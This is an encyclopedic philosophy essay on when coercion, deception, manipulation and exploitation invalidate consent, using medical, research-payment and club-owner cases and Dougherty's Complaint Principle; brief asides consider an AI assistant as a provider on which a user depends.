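# When influence invalidates consent: coercion, deception and manipulation

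## What valid consent does and how influence can defeat it

Consent is the act or attitude by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. It matters wherever people have rights over their bodies, property or private affairs, as when a patient agrees to an operation or a householder lets a neighbour cross the lawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, during the twentieth century, the requirement of consent in medicine replaced an older ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best.

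People can also get others to agree by using threats, lies, flattery or pressure. Some of these methods deprive the agreement of its moral force, while others seem not to, and philosophers disagree about which methods do this and why.

### What consent changes

Dougherty (2019) begins *Why does duress undermine consent?* with the example of a haircut. If you let a hairdresser cut your hair, the hairdresser is permitted to cut it. But if you agree to an avant-garde style only because the hairdresser is threatening you with the scissors, the cut still wrongs you.

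The difference lies in a directed duty, which is a duty to do or not do something that one person owes to another in particular. For example, a stranger owes you a duty not to pinch you. Because he owes it to you, you may demand beforehand that he keep his hands off, and even grab his wrist. If he pinches you anyway, he wrongs you as well as breaking a general rule, and he owes you an apology and perhaps compensation. Valid consent releases him from the duty, so you can no longer complain that the pinch wrongs you.

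Surgery is the standard medical example of what consent does. DeGrazia and Millum (2021) point out in *Autonomy* that cutting open a competent patient is assault if the surgeon has no permission, but appropriate treatment if the patient has given it. This permission is narrow, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* shows with the example of a blood test. A patient who agrees to the test allows a particular doctor to put a needle into his arm and take blood, but he has not allowed anyone else to do so or agreed to a hug.

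Consent settles only what the consent-receiver (the person whose conduct the agreement is meant to permit) owes to the consent-giver. If a surgeon starts an agreed operation while another of her patients bleeds next door, she wrongs the patient next door but not the one on the table. Consent can also be valid when it is unwise. DeGrazia and Millum hold that someone may validly agree to a lip piercing and later regret it, and that a patient's consent can be invalid even when the treatment is the best thing for him.

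### Token consent and valid consent

A person can therefore say yes without giving permission. Token consent is the act or attitude of agreeing, such as a signature, a nod, or even silence when the chair of a meeting asks for objections. Valid consent is consent that releases the other party from the duty. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines it formally: a person's act is valid consent to φ, where φ is whatever the other person proposes to do, if and only if she waives her right against φ by that act. The customer facing the scissors gives token consent without waiving any right.

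The definition leaves open when a waiver succeeds, which a theory of consent must explain. It also leaves open how to judge a consent-receiver who makes an honest mistake about whether consent is valid. For example, a nurse may have good reason to think a patient's agreement is valid when it is not, and we would hardly blame her for going ahead.

Criminal lawyers commonly use the word "consent" only for valid agreement, so where a philosopher would call consent invalid, a lawyer would say there was none. Philosophers also disagree substantively about validity. DeGrazia and Millum treat it as all or nothing, while Dougherty has argued for a middle category of consent that makes an act less gravely wrong without making it permissible.

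### The usual conditions

On most accounts, consent is valid only if the person is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. Some accounts add further conditions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) also requires that the person intend to consent and that what they consent to be acceptable, since an agreement to become a slave is not binding. Disputes about influence mostly concern the first three conditions.

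Competence is the ability to think about a decision in light of one's own values and to decide accordingly. Many bioethicists assess it separately for each decision, because someone may be able to choose her clothes but not to weigh up whether to join a drug trial. A sedative can take away a person's competence, but talking to her rarely does.

Information is harder to define because it covers both what the consent-receiver discloses and what the consent-giver understands. DeGrazia and Millum require much disclosure but very little understanding. In their view, the consent-giver needs to understand only that he is consenting, how to signal it, and what the other person will then be allowed to do. Many other writers require more understanding because they think disclosure is pointless unless it leads to comprehension.

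DeGrazia and Millum defend their view with the case of Diego, who has a sore neck. A friend who doesn't know the danger offers to "crack" it, twists too far and injures him. In a second version, an osteopath offers to do the same and twists just as far, but knows the movement is unsafe and doesn't say so. Diego understands as much in one version as in the other, yet his consent seems valid with the friend and invalid with the osteopath. If that judgment is right, the osteopath's silence invalidates the consent, rather than Diego's ignorance alone.

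DeGrazia and Millum define voluntariness as agreeing intentionally and free of another party's illegitimate control. Much of the difficulty is in specifying which ways of influencing a decision are illegitimate, since everyone who gives advice hopes to influence one.

### One operation, several ways of asking

Suppose Joan, a competent adult, has a failing heart valve. One patient in ten dies from the operation to replace it. Without the operation, she will probably live a few more years, increasingly short of breath, before the valve kills her. A sensible person could decide either way. Her surgeon wants her to go ahead, and Joan signs the consent form. The surgeon could have got her to sign the same form in different ways, with the operation and the odds unchanged.

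The surgeon might set out the evidence and advise Joan to have the operation. DeGrazia and Millum note that such honest advice can amount to "This operation or your life!", which sounds like a robber's demand. But unlike a robber, the surgeon did not create the danger and cannot call it off. Her advice is rational persuasion, influence that works only by giving reasons, and nobody thinks it invalidates consent.

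Now suppose the surgeon says she will stop prescribing the heart drugs Joan is entitled to unless Joan signs. This is coercion, which is usually thought to violate the requirement that consent be voluntary. Joan is competent and knows the facts, but she ought to be able to refuse the operation and keep her drugs, and the surgeon has removed that option.

Suppose instead that the surgeon lies and says that one patient in a hundred dies. She could also deceive Joan without saying anything false, by listing infection, bleeding and pain as the risks and leaving out stroke, since Joan would assume the list was complete. Deception most obviously breaches the information condition. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, argue that it also breaches voluntariness. They argue that a surgeon who lies about risks controls the patient's decision by controlling the information he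 bases it on, and that she has no more right to do that than to threaten him.

Writers disagree about what manipulation is and whether it can invalidate consent. The surgeon might sigh and tell Joan how let down she will feel if Joan refuses, or say that 90% of patients survive rather than that 10% die. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* uses the same figures to show how equivalent descriptions predictably lead patients to different choices. Joan still has all her options and all the facts, so it is not obvious that the surgeon has breached any condition of valid consent. Those who think manipulation can defeat consent usually say it undermines voluntariness. DeGrazia and Millum deny that manipulation is enough to invalidate consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as open for mild cases, such as a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning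 and the end of a prognosis.

In the last version, the surgeon says only true things, but she chooses, orders and times them for their likely effect on Joan. The question of whether this invalidates consent arises for artificial intelligence because a system far more capable than its user might get the user to agree in the same way, without threats or lies.

### Wrongful, invalidating, excusing

Each version raises three separate questions, which we would conflate if we asked only whether the surgeon behaved badly. Did she wrong Joan by influencing her in this way? Does Joan's signature permit the operation? And is Joan less responsible for what she did under that influence, for example if she broke a promise to her sister by signing?

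Kiener, in *Coercion*, uses a threat to break someone's window to separate whether a threat is wrongful from whether it excuses what the victim does and whether it invalidates the victim's consent. The threat "kill this person, or I break your window" is wrongful, but it could not excuse a killing. If the threat is instead meant to extract consent to a contract or a medical procedure, Kiener thinks it may also be too slight to invalidate the consent, because the victim may have another way out or be able to claim compensation for the glass. Theorists explain such cases differently. On Kiener's reading, Kimberly Ferzan takes coercion to have the same conditions everywhere, applied more strictly in some contexts than in others, whereas Mitchell Berman thinks the conditions themselves change.

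Dougherty would disagree with the verdict about consent. He describes a bully who threatens to smash a victim's glasses unless the victim submits to a pinch, and he holds that the consent is invalid even though glasses are replaceable. He accepts that duress (pressure created by attaching a penalty to refusal) excuses wrongdoing only when a person could not reasonably withstand it. But he sees no reason to apply that threshold to consent, which he thinks is invalid if the person agreed because of the threat. Bromwich and Millum do want a threshold, and observe that a threat to stroke someone's hair would not control his decision about fifty dollars. That example is not much of a problem for Dougherty, since a threat that doesn't influence the decision wouldn't invalidate consent under his test either. They disagree about weak threats that do change a person's decision, and there Dougherty's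 view seems stronger. Excusing a killing because of a threat to a window would make an innocent person bear the harm, whereas refusing to honour consent extracted by the same threat burdens only the person who made it, at least when that person is also the one who wants the consent.

Influence can also wrong someone, or give them a genuine grievance, without invalidating their consent. Dougherty describes a club owner whose spouse demands entry to the VIP area and threatens to take their custom elsewhere. The spouse is free to do that, but the threat is humiliating in the circumstances, and the owner gives in. The owner has a genuine grievance about the humiliation, but the consent is valid because that grievance does not concern the consequence attached to refusing. DeGrazia and Millum reach a similar conclusion about a cancer patient who is refusing chemotherapy. His doctors send in a young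 colleague he is fond of, who laughs at his jokes and scolds him gently, and he agrees because he wants to please her. They call this pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong unless a stronger consideration justifies it, and they think the benefit to him might well justify it. They count his consent as valid whether or not it does, and they do not think this sort of manipulation is enough to excuse someone who does wrong under it.

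Consent can also be invalid when nobody has behaved badly. If Joan were delirious but showed no sign of it, a careful surgeon could ask for her consent in good faith, and the consent she signed would still be invalid.

### Two families of explanation

According to one family of explanations, consent is invalid when the consent-giver's choice is defective. Joan knew too little, or had too little freedom, for the decision to count as her own. This explains the lie about the death rate well, but it explains threats less well, because a patient whose only alternative is death may have as little choice as a robber's victim and can still consent to surgery. Dougherty describes two cases in which a club owner faces the same loss, one from a lawful boycott and the other from slander, and only the slander invalidates the consent. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*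 makes a related distinction among theories of coercion, and places most work since Robert Nozick's influential 1969 essay among the theories that focus on the victim's situation.

According to the other family of views, consent fails because whoever induced it acted wrongly in doing so. When the surgeon protests "but you agreed", Joan can reply that the surgeon had no business getting her agreement that way. This explains why Diego's consent is invalid with the osteopath but valid with the friend. Defenders of such views must separately explain which inducements are wrongful, and why a humiliating one may leave consent valid. They must also settle whose wrong counts. Suppose Joan's husband frightens her into signing and the surgeon has threatened no one. If only the consent-receiver's conduct matters, as Kiener (2021) proposes, it is hard to explain how Joan's consent could be invalid, whereas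 Dougherty lets a third party's threat invalidate it directly.

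## How threats differ from offers

If consent fails because someone obtained it wrongfully, we need to know which ways of obtaining it are wrongful. Most philosophers begin with the difference between a threat and an offer. When Joan's surgeon says she will stop prescribing the heart drugs unless Joan signs, that is a threat. If she said she would waive her fee if Joan signed, that would be an offer. Roughly, to threaten someone is to propose leaving her worse off if she refuses, and to make her an offer is to propose leaving her better off if she agrees. Kiener notes that many theorists have assumed that only threats can coerce.

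Threats and offers can take the same form, with the speaker saying what he will do if the other person agrees and what he will do if she refuses. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her purse and leave her alone if she hands it over. A travel agent tells a customer that he will give her a holiday if she pays and nothing if she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion distinguishes the two by comparing the outcome the person likes less with how things would otherwise stand for her. Being hurt is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their purses, so the robber is making a threat. The agent is making an offer, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one. Some proposals, which philosophers call "throffers", combine a reward for agreeing with a penalty for refusing. On this test, they count as threats.

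The baseline is the situation we use for the comparison. It is obvious in everyday cases, but most disputes about coercion are about cases where it isn't.

### Choosing a baseline

In his 1969 essay, Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can refer to what would usually happen, which gives a statistical baseline, or to what morality requires, which gives a moral baseline.

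In Nozick's best-known example, whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does some unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave loses nothing by refusing. But nobody ought to beat or own him, and compared with that, refusing leaves him much worse off, which makes the proposal a threat. Most people think the owner coerces him.

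Nozick used another case to argue that the moral baseline is not always the right one. A dealer who regularly sells an addict a dose for $20 says he will now sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable. Suppose morality requires the dealer to sell no drugs at all. Then an addict who goes without is no worse off than he would be if the dealer acted morally, yet Nozick thinks the dealer has threatened him. Nozick therefore proposes that where the baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. That is the moral baseline for the slave, who would rather not be beaten, and the usual course of events for the addict, who would rather buy his dose on the old terms.

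Michael Gorr objected that if preferences matter when the baselines differ, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree. Confining Nozick's rule to the hard cases therefore looks arbitrary, and Gorr would let preferences count in every case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leads to trouble. Workers would prefer to get their wages without working, so an employer who says he will fire people who shirk would be coercing them, which seems absurd.

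The rule also seems to misclassify price rises as threats. The 2026 course handout *Coercion: Nozick* compares the dealer with a shop that has sold bread at the same price for a year and then raises it sharply. Customers prefer the old price, but the shop has made them a worse offer, not a threat. The dealer could likewise say that his terms have changed.

Harry Frankfurt made the same point with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His alternative baseline is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened, which the companion handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* calls the subtraction baseline. The robber is threatening the passer-by, because she would have both her purse and her safety without him. The merchant is making an offer even at the higher price, because his customers would have none of his goods if he weren't there.

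On its own, this baseline would imply that nobody can threaten a person by withholding a benefit, however badly she needs it. Frankfurt therefore adds that withholding a benefit is a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power. This requires that she cannot readily get the benefit elsewhere, that she needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and that he demands something unfair or improper in return. A dealer who requires an addict to beat someone up in return for a dose meets these conditions if the addict has no other supplier.

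But it is not clear how much to subtract. If we take away only the slave owner's proposal, the slave gets his usual beating and the proposal is an offer. If we take away the owner altogether, there is no beating and the proposal is a threat. Frankfurt's appeal to an improper price also brings back a moral judgment that subtraction seemed to avoid. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) doubts that the price has to be improper. He borrows an example from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has funded a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman thinks the donor coerces the college, even though the donor owes it nothing and his demand is just.

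### Coercion with and without morality

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives the most influential moralised account of coercion, on which a proposal coerces only if it is morally illegitimate. The proposer must indicate that, if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable alternative to giving in. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett 2019) quotes a later version, by Wertheimer and F. G. Miller, that applies specifically to consent. On that version, coercion invalidates consent only if the coercer proposes to violate one of the consent-giver's rights, or to fail in an obligation to her, and she has no reasonable alternative.

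*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) adapts a pair of cases that show the strength of this approach. A private pharmacist charges a customer $50, a fair and affordable price, for medicine she urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to give the same medicine away, demands a $50 bribe for it. Each customer must pay $50 or go without, but only the one who paid the bribe could ask for her money back on the grounds that the pharmacist coerced her. Unlike the other customer, she had a right to free medicine. An account that looked only at the customers' options would have trouble telling the cases apart.

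Wertheimer's requirement about alternatives is also moral. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but if the same threat were used to make her commit murder, refusing would still be a reasonable choice.

Zimmerman thinks moralised accounts of coercion get the order of explanation wrong. Socialists and their opponents have long argued over whether capitalists coerce their workers, and both sides assume that coercion would count against capitalism. On a moralised account, we would have to decide whether capitalists act within their rights before we could say whether they coerce anyone, and the charge of coercion would then add nothing. Zimmerman holds that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. A robbery victim does what he most wants to do in the circumstances, but he has a strong desire not to be made to choose between his money and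 his life.

His own account begins with a threshold. Suppose P tries to get Q to do A by threatening a consequence T, and let u stand for how good an outcome is for Q. P coerces Q only if

u(A without T) − u(T without A) ≥ n,

where n is some positive amount. A robber's threat easily passes. A threat to tie your shoelaces together unless you hand over your money does not, because losing the money is worse. Zimmerman is unsure about a threat to throw ink on your $200 blazer unless you pay $199, and he doubts that n can be made precise.

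Other non-moralised accounts use different tests for coercion. Joel Feinberg measures it by how unwelcome the victim finds her alternatives and how much pressure she feels, so the threat of a pat on the back could coerce a man who is terrified of being patted. Serena Olsaretti asks whether a proposal would leave someone unacceptably worse off, which she judges by an objective list of needs. Scott Anderson, in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, drops baselines and focuses on the coercer's power. He thinks coercion consists in using an ability to enforce decisions on other people, typically by force or the threat of it.

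### Four test cases

All these writers agree about the armed robber. He threatens to do something that he has no right to do and that is far worse than what would normally happen, and he has the power to do it.

Moralised and non-moralised accounts of coercion disagree about a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". If she is acting legitimately, a moralised account implies that she is not coercing the gunman. Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, finds this hard to accept. He argues that states stop private groups from threatening force even for admirable aims. To explain what those groups may not do, we need a word for the technique that applies whoever uses it. He also rejects the reply that the officer's threat is at least pro tanto wrong, because we don't usually think threats made to defend other people are pro tanto wrong.

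Anderson's argument is a good reason to have a non-moralised concept of coercion, but a weaker reason to use that concept to decide whether consent is valid. In a plea bargain, a prosecutor says she will try a defendant for a serious crime unless he pleads guilty to a lesser one. As Gauthier explains in *Just Bargains*, Wertheimer thinks this is not coercion, because the defendant is no worse off than he has a right to be in relation to the prosecutor. The defendant is under heavy pressure, but courts hold him to his plea. Zimmerman would object only to a prosecutor who knows her case is weak and brings the serious charge to frighten the defendant. A moralised theorist can say the same by holding that defendants have a right not to face charges brought for that purpose. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moralised accounts often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates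 consent, and may have to add a judgment about legitimacy or about how harmful the alternatives were.

Blackmail is harder for moralised accounts to explain. Suppose someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless he joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is permissible, so the criminal would be no worse off than he has a right to be. Yet few people would want to rely on his consent. The statistical baseline gives the more natural answer if the blackmailer would otherwise have kept quiet, and Feinberg could point to the pressure. Some moralised theorists say that a threat to do something legitimate is still illegitimate if the threatener connects it unduly with what he demands. They would then have to explain why the prosecutor's connection is acceptable, perhaps because a plea concerns the crime itself and the clinical trial does not. Millum and Garnett (2020),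 in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, accept the rights-based account but concede that blackmail is a long-standing problem for it. They leave open the possibility that blackmail does not undermine consent after all, but having to accept that would be a serious drawback of the theory.

The last case is rescue for a fee. A lifeguard sees a swimmer in trouble and demands a large payment before he will help. She would be worse off if he weren't there, but she has a right to expect more of a lifeguard, so Wertheimer counts his demand as coercive. If a passer-by demands the same sum, the verdict depends on whether strangers owe each other easy rescues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observes that if they don't, he could ask an exorbitant price for a riskless rescue without threatening or coercing her. Frankfurt could still call the demand a threat, because the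 passer-by has her in his power and asks an unfair price.

Zimmerman agrees that the passer-by does not coerce the swimmer, unless he threw her in or secretly took the life jacket out of her boat. But Zimmerman adds that her promise to hand over her life savings is probably just as void if the passer-by is innocent, because the terms are so exploitative. If that is right, consent to an offer can be invalid even when the offer is not coercive.

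### Whether an offer can coerce

Feinberg's most discussed example is the lecherous millionaire. A woman's child will die without treatment that she cannot afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg says that the millionaire coerces her because he arranges her options so that she has "no choice" but to comply or suffer something unacceptable. The millionaire did not make the child ill or the mother poor, but Feinberg does not think coercion requires this.

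Wertheimer replies that the millionaire behaves badly but does not coerce the mother. She has no right to his money, and his offer leaves her no worse off. Wertheimer compares her to a patient with gangrene whose doctor says she will die unless he amputates her leg. The patient's consent, like consent to other life-saving surgery, is valid even though she has no reasonable alternative. But the two proposals differ in a way that matters, since the amputation itself treats the patient, while sex is only a condition the millionaire sets for giving the mother money.

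Gauthier draws a different contrast, based on what prevents each woman from getting what she would most like. Disease prevents the patient from living with both legs, while only her society's way of paying for health care prevents the mother from getting her child treated without having to sleep with anyone. Gauthier adds that Wertheimer does condemn an employer who offers a job in return for sex, partly because employers forbidden to make such offers would still need workers and would have to make fairer offers. Gauthier thinks forbidding the millionaire's offer might also help poor women in the long run, by preventing a market that depends on inequality and deepens it.

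That may be a good reason to prohibit the offer, but it does not settle whether this mother's consent is valid. If the state owed her child treatment, the state has wronged her, but it does not follow that the millionaire has taken away anything he owed her. Calling her consent invalid accuses him of having sex with her without her permission, which is a much more serious charge than exploiting her.

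Zimmerman also thinks that offers can coerce, but only when the proposer is blocking something better. He imagines an island with two factories, both with terrible jobs. The owner of one kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and the next day offers him a job as an alternative to starving. In a second version, the owner of the other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, finds the man first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman says that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because the man would strongly prefer to be back on the mainland and the kidnapper actively prevents that feasible alternative. Similarly, Zimmerman is inclined to say that someone who secretly corners the market in penicillin coerces the patients he overcharges, while someone who owns the only stock left after an accident merely exploits them.

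It is hard to say what counts as preventing. A later encyclopedia entry, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, reports Lawrence Alexander's objection that a capitalist could give all his capital to his workers, who would certainly prefer that. By keeping it he prevents them from having it, so every wage offer would be coercive. Zimmerman records a troublesome pair of cases that an editor put to him. In one, P steals Q's car and offers to return it if Q does a disagreeable task. In the other, Q had stolen the car from P, who takes it back and then makes the same offer. P takes the car from Q in both cases, but Zimmerman thinks the offer is plainly coercive when P is the thief and is unsure when P is the owner. The obvious explanation is that the owner had a right to take the car, but a non-moralised account cannot use that explanation.

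Zimmerman and Wertheimer are closer than they look once we allow for rights. The kidnapper owes his victim passage home, so leaving him to starve would violate the man's rights, and the job offer counts as a threat when measured against the moral baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may be largely verbal, since the kidnapping coerces the victim and the offer only takes advantage of it.

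### Payment, exploitation and undue inducement

Ethics committees regularly face a less dramatic version of the problem. Millum and Garnett describe a drug company that wants to test a blood-pressure medicine in a country where most local people live on less than a dollar a day. The study is not very risky, and participants who complete it get about $100. The committee wants the payment cut because it would be "coercive". In a survey of committee members, researchers and others by Emily Largent and colleagues, 82% agreed that it is coercion if participants feel they have no reasonable alternative but to take part because of the payment. 65% thought it was coercion if the payment merely led people to take part when they otherwise would not, a standard that would make most paid work coercive.

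On Wertheimer's account the committee is mistaken, because the researchers do not owe anyone $100 and so are making an offer. Millum and Garnett agree as far as consent is concerned, but they think the committee may have noticed something else, which they call coercion as subjection. It has three conditions. First, a person does something because it is her only way of avoiding something she considers unacceptably bad. Second, someone else got her to do it by helping to make it her only way, and adding an offer to her poor options is enough for this. Third, the other person's motives include purposes she does not share. The villagers need money and the researchers want data, so the villagers are probably serving the researchers' purposes because they have to.

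Millum and Garnett consider being subject to another's will a harm to be weighed against the benefits, and think it usually leaves consent valid. They give the example of a study that offers free treatment to people with HIV who cannot get it elsewhere, in return for samples and data. Patients who don't care about the research are subject to the researchers' will, but running the study seems clearly permissible. Alex John London replies that if people have a right not to be subject to another's will, subjection violates that right and so undermines consent. Millum and Garnett answer that the HIV study would then be impermissible, though they allow that especially severe subjection might violate a right.

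On a widely accepted view, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of her vulnerability. Garnett uses the sale of a kidney to distinguish exploitation from subjection. A starving man who accepts $1,000 for his kidney, far below its market price, is both subject to the buyer's will and exploited. If the buyer had paid a million dollars, the seller would have had just as little choice, but it would be much harder to say that the buyer exploited him. The committee's remedy of cutting the payment therefore makes things worse, because the villagers receive less for taking part and still have no better alternative.

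Wertheimer and Miller define undue inducement as an incentive that predictably makes people decide irrationally by the standard of their own settled values. Such an incentive would threaten consent by impairing the person's judgment, even if the offer were fair and she had plenty of alternatives. There is little sign that payment for research has this effect. Millum and Garnett cite one study in which higher payments made people more willing to join a hypothetical trial without appearing to blind them to its risks, and another in which volunteers who came mainly for the money understood the study better than those who didn't. Abadie, Anderson and colleagues complain in *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (2025) that ethics bodies have little guidance on which influence is "undue" and often default to keeping payments low.

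### Depending on a provider

The same questions arise when someone has come to rely on another's help. Suppose Peter is housebound, and for three years an assistant has ordered his food and medicines, dealt with his bank and kept him company. The assistant could be a self-employed carer or an AI system run by a company. Peter then learns that the help will continue only if he agrees to have everything said in his home recorded.

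On the statistical baseline this is a threat, because Peter expects the help to continue. But the same reasoning made the higher price of bread a threat. The subtraction baseline requires us to guess what Peter's life would have been like if the assistant had never come. He might have struggled for three years, or found a neighbour to help. Frankfurt's conditions for having someone in one's power are more useful. Peter needs the help, and he may have no other source of it. The requirement looks improper if the recordings have nothing to do with his care, and less so if the assistant needs them to do its work.

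On Zimmerman's account, whether the provider's offer is coercive depends on why Peter has nowhere else to turn. It is coercive if the provider has refused to release the records another assistant would need, or has turned away relatives who wanted to help, but not if the provider has simply been better than its rivals. Joan McGregor, who rejects baselines, thinks more broadly that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether some serious evil befalls the weaker, and the stronger takes advantage of this. By that standard the provider probably coerces Peter even if it did nothing to make him dependent. Feinberg's account gives the same result if Peter dreads the loss enough. Anderson's gives a less clear result because he models coercion on force. A provider that merely stops coming does not use force, though one that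 could lock Peter out of his bank account would have something closer to the power Anderson describes.

For Wertheimer, whether the provider is making Peter a threat or an offer depends on what it owes him. A carer may have promised to stay or have a professional duty not to abandon him, while a monthly subscription may entitle him to nothing after the month ends. If the provider owes him nothing more, it is making an offer, and his consent to the recordings is valid however much he fears losing the help. Garnett considers a man whose partner threatens to leave unless he cuts himself off from his religious community. The man has no right to have the relationship continue, but Garnett counts this as subjection because his partner is using his dependence to control him.

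Some of these tests are harder to apply to a machine. Subjection depends on the motives of whoever makes the proposal. If an AI system has no purposes of its own, Peter can be subject only to the will of the company behind it. Wertheimer's test does not depend on motives, so it applies equally to a carer and a company's software, provided that someone owes Peter the help.

Wertheimer's approach fits the question of validity best, but it is too lenient if it counts only the duties the provider had at the start. Someone who leads a blind stranger across a road had no duty to offer, but he may not stop halfway and demand payment. A provider that has encouraged a person to depend on it for years is in a similar position. It owes Peter at least the records and the time he needs to find help elsewhere, so it is threatening him if it proposes to cut him off at once unless he agrees to the recordings.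 The proposal would be an offer if the provider first gave him proper notice and a real chance to move, and then said that it would stay on only with the recordings.

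## Why a threat from one person or another defeats consent

Suppose the provider does threaten Peter, and he agrees to the recordings because of the threat. Most people would say that his consent is invalid, but it is harder to say why. The natural answer is that the threat makes his consent insufficiently voluntary, because the decision isn't really his own.

### Boycott and Slander

Dougherty tests this answer with two cases in which a customer called Uncool wants to get into a club's VIP area. In Boycott, he says that unless the owner lets him in, he will stop coming and the club will lose $1,000 in profit. In Slander, he says that unless she does, he will spread false rumours and the club will lose the same amount. The owner can't afford the loss and gives in both times. Dougherty thinks her consent is valid in Boycott but not in Slander. That seems right, since customers may take their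 money elsewhere but may not tell lies about a business.

Yet the owner makes much the same choice each time, giving in for the same reason with the same sum at stake. Any measure of her freedom or willingness would give the same result in both cases, so it can't explain why only one consent is valid. Making the test stricter or looser wouldn't help, because both consents would still pass or fail together.

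This pair of cases is a problem for two well-known accounts. Frankfurt held that coercion undermines autonomy because the victim does not want to act on the motive that moves him. Dougherty replies, following Japa Pallikkathayil and Stephen White, that victims do endorse giving in, given their situation. Heidi Hurd argued that duress invalidates consent by excusing the person from responsibility for giving it. But the owner is responsible for her choice in both cases. Dougherty compares her to someone who sets off a fire alarm to stop an attacker from smashing her foot. That person is responsible for setting off the alarm, but she had a good reason to do it.

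Defenders of accounts based on agency can best reply by adding a second condition. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that a powerful threat takes control of a decision that belongs to the victim, but that this invalidates consent only if the threat is also illegitimate. In his example, Flora is tired of her boyfriend Ivan lounging around the flat, and tells him to pay rent or she will leave. Ivan may dread this more than a broken nose, so her threat may well control his decision. But his consent to paying the rent is still valid, because she is entitled to leave him. Similarly, Uncool may control the owner's decision in both cases, but he does so illegitimately only in Slander.

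This gives the right verdicts, and agency still helps explain, for example, why feeble threats don't invalidate consent. But the difference between Boycott and Slander now depends on what Uncool has a right to do, not on the owner's agency.

We could instead build legitimacy into the meaning of "voluntary". In *Voluntary Consent*, Kiener holds that consent is voluntary if and only if the process of obtaining it meets certain principles of interpersonal justification, which rule out illegitimate control by the consent-receiver. On his account, voluntariness does not depend on how willing the person felt or how many options she had. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* accordingly treats the difficulty of resisting an influence as only an imperfect proxy for illegitimate control. Defining "voluntary" this way preserves the idea that threats make consent involuntary, but it explains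 little until we know which kinds of control are illegitimate. Similarly, Dougherty argues that if people define voluntary action as action free from coercion, then in saying that coerced consent is not voluntary, they are saying only that it is coerced.

### Five more cases

Dougherty uses two cases to argue that consent can be invalid even when the consent-receiver does not intend to control the other person by illegitimate means. In Warning, Angry knows that he will lose control and smash Victim's glasses if she doesn't let him pinch her, and he warns her only out of concern for her. In Reputation, Menace says nothing. Fearful hears from a reliable source that Menace tends to smash the glasses of people who refuse him a pinch, so he lets Menace pinch him. The consent is invalid in both cases, though neither Angry nor Menace need be trying to control anyone. It matters that they would commit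 the violence themselves, whereas a doctor who warns a patient about a disease would not be causing it.

On Wertheimer's moralised account, whether a threat invalidates consent depends on whether the penalty would violate the consent-giver's rights. This is too narrow. In Distant Bomb, Terrorist threatens to blow up a city centre unless Farmer, who lives elsewhere, lets Terrorist pinch him. The explosion would violate other people's rights but not Farmer's, yet Farmer's consent to the pinch is plainly invalid.

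Pallikkathayil's broader explanation is that a threat invalidates consent by removing an option that the person is entitled to have when she decides. This covers Farmer, who is entitled to refuse a pinch without anyone dying. Dougherty thinks it covers too much, and credits the objection to Hallie Liberto. In Crockery Dilemma, Bully threatens to smash Victim's vase unless Bystander smashes Victim's teapot. Bystander can't stop Bully, and Victim asks Bystander to smash the teapot. Bully has taken away Victim's option of keeping both, which she is entitled to. But Bystander does not wrong her by doing as she asks, so her consent must have released him from his duty to leave the teapot alone.

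A third party's threat can also invalidate consent, so we can't repair the explanation by counting only threats from the consent-receiver. In the case Third-Party Acquiescence, Bully threatens to smash Victim's glasses unless she asks Stranger to pinch her. Bully will be satisfied once she asks, whether or not Stranger pinches her. Stranger knows all this. Victim makes the request, but Stranger would clearly wrong her by pinching her, even though he has threatened no one.

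### The Complaint Principle

Dougherty's own account starts from an argument the victim could have with a bully who has pinched her after threatening her glasses. When she complains about the pinch, he answers that she consented. She can reply that she consented only because he threatened her, and that he wronged her by threatening her. Because she has this further complaint, he can't use her consent to answer her complaint about the pinch. Dougherty takes the core of this idea from David Owens, who holds that duress invalidates consent because duress wrongs the person who consents.

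In its final form, the Complaint Principle applies when a person X consents to Y's doing some act A. Her consent is defeasibly invalid, meaning invalid unless a specific exception applies, if three conditions hold:

1. X consents only because someone is attaching a penalty to her refusal.
2. X has a legitimate complaint against someone's making the penalty depend on her refusal.
3. Her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives for refusing.

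The first condition excludes threats that make no difference. If you have already decided to lend your sister your spare room, and someone then threatens to penalize you if you change your mind, your sister is still permitted to stay.

The second condition distinguishes Slander from Boycott. It also covers Distant Bomb, because Farmer can complain that Terrorist has made other people's lives depend on Farmer's answer. Farmer would have a similar complaint if Terrorist had made those lives depend on whether Farmer grew barley.

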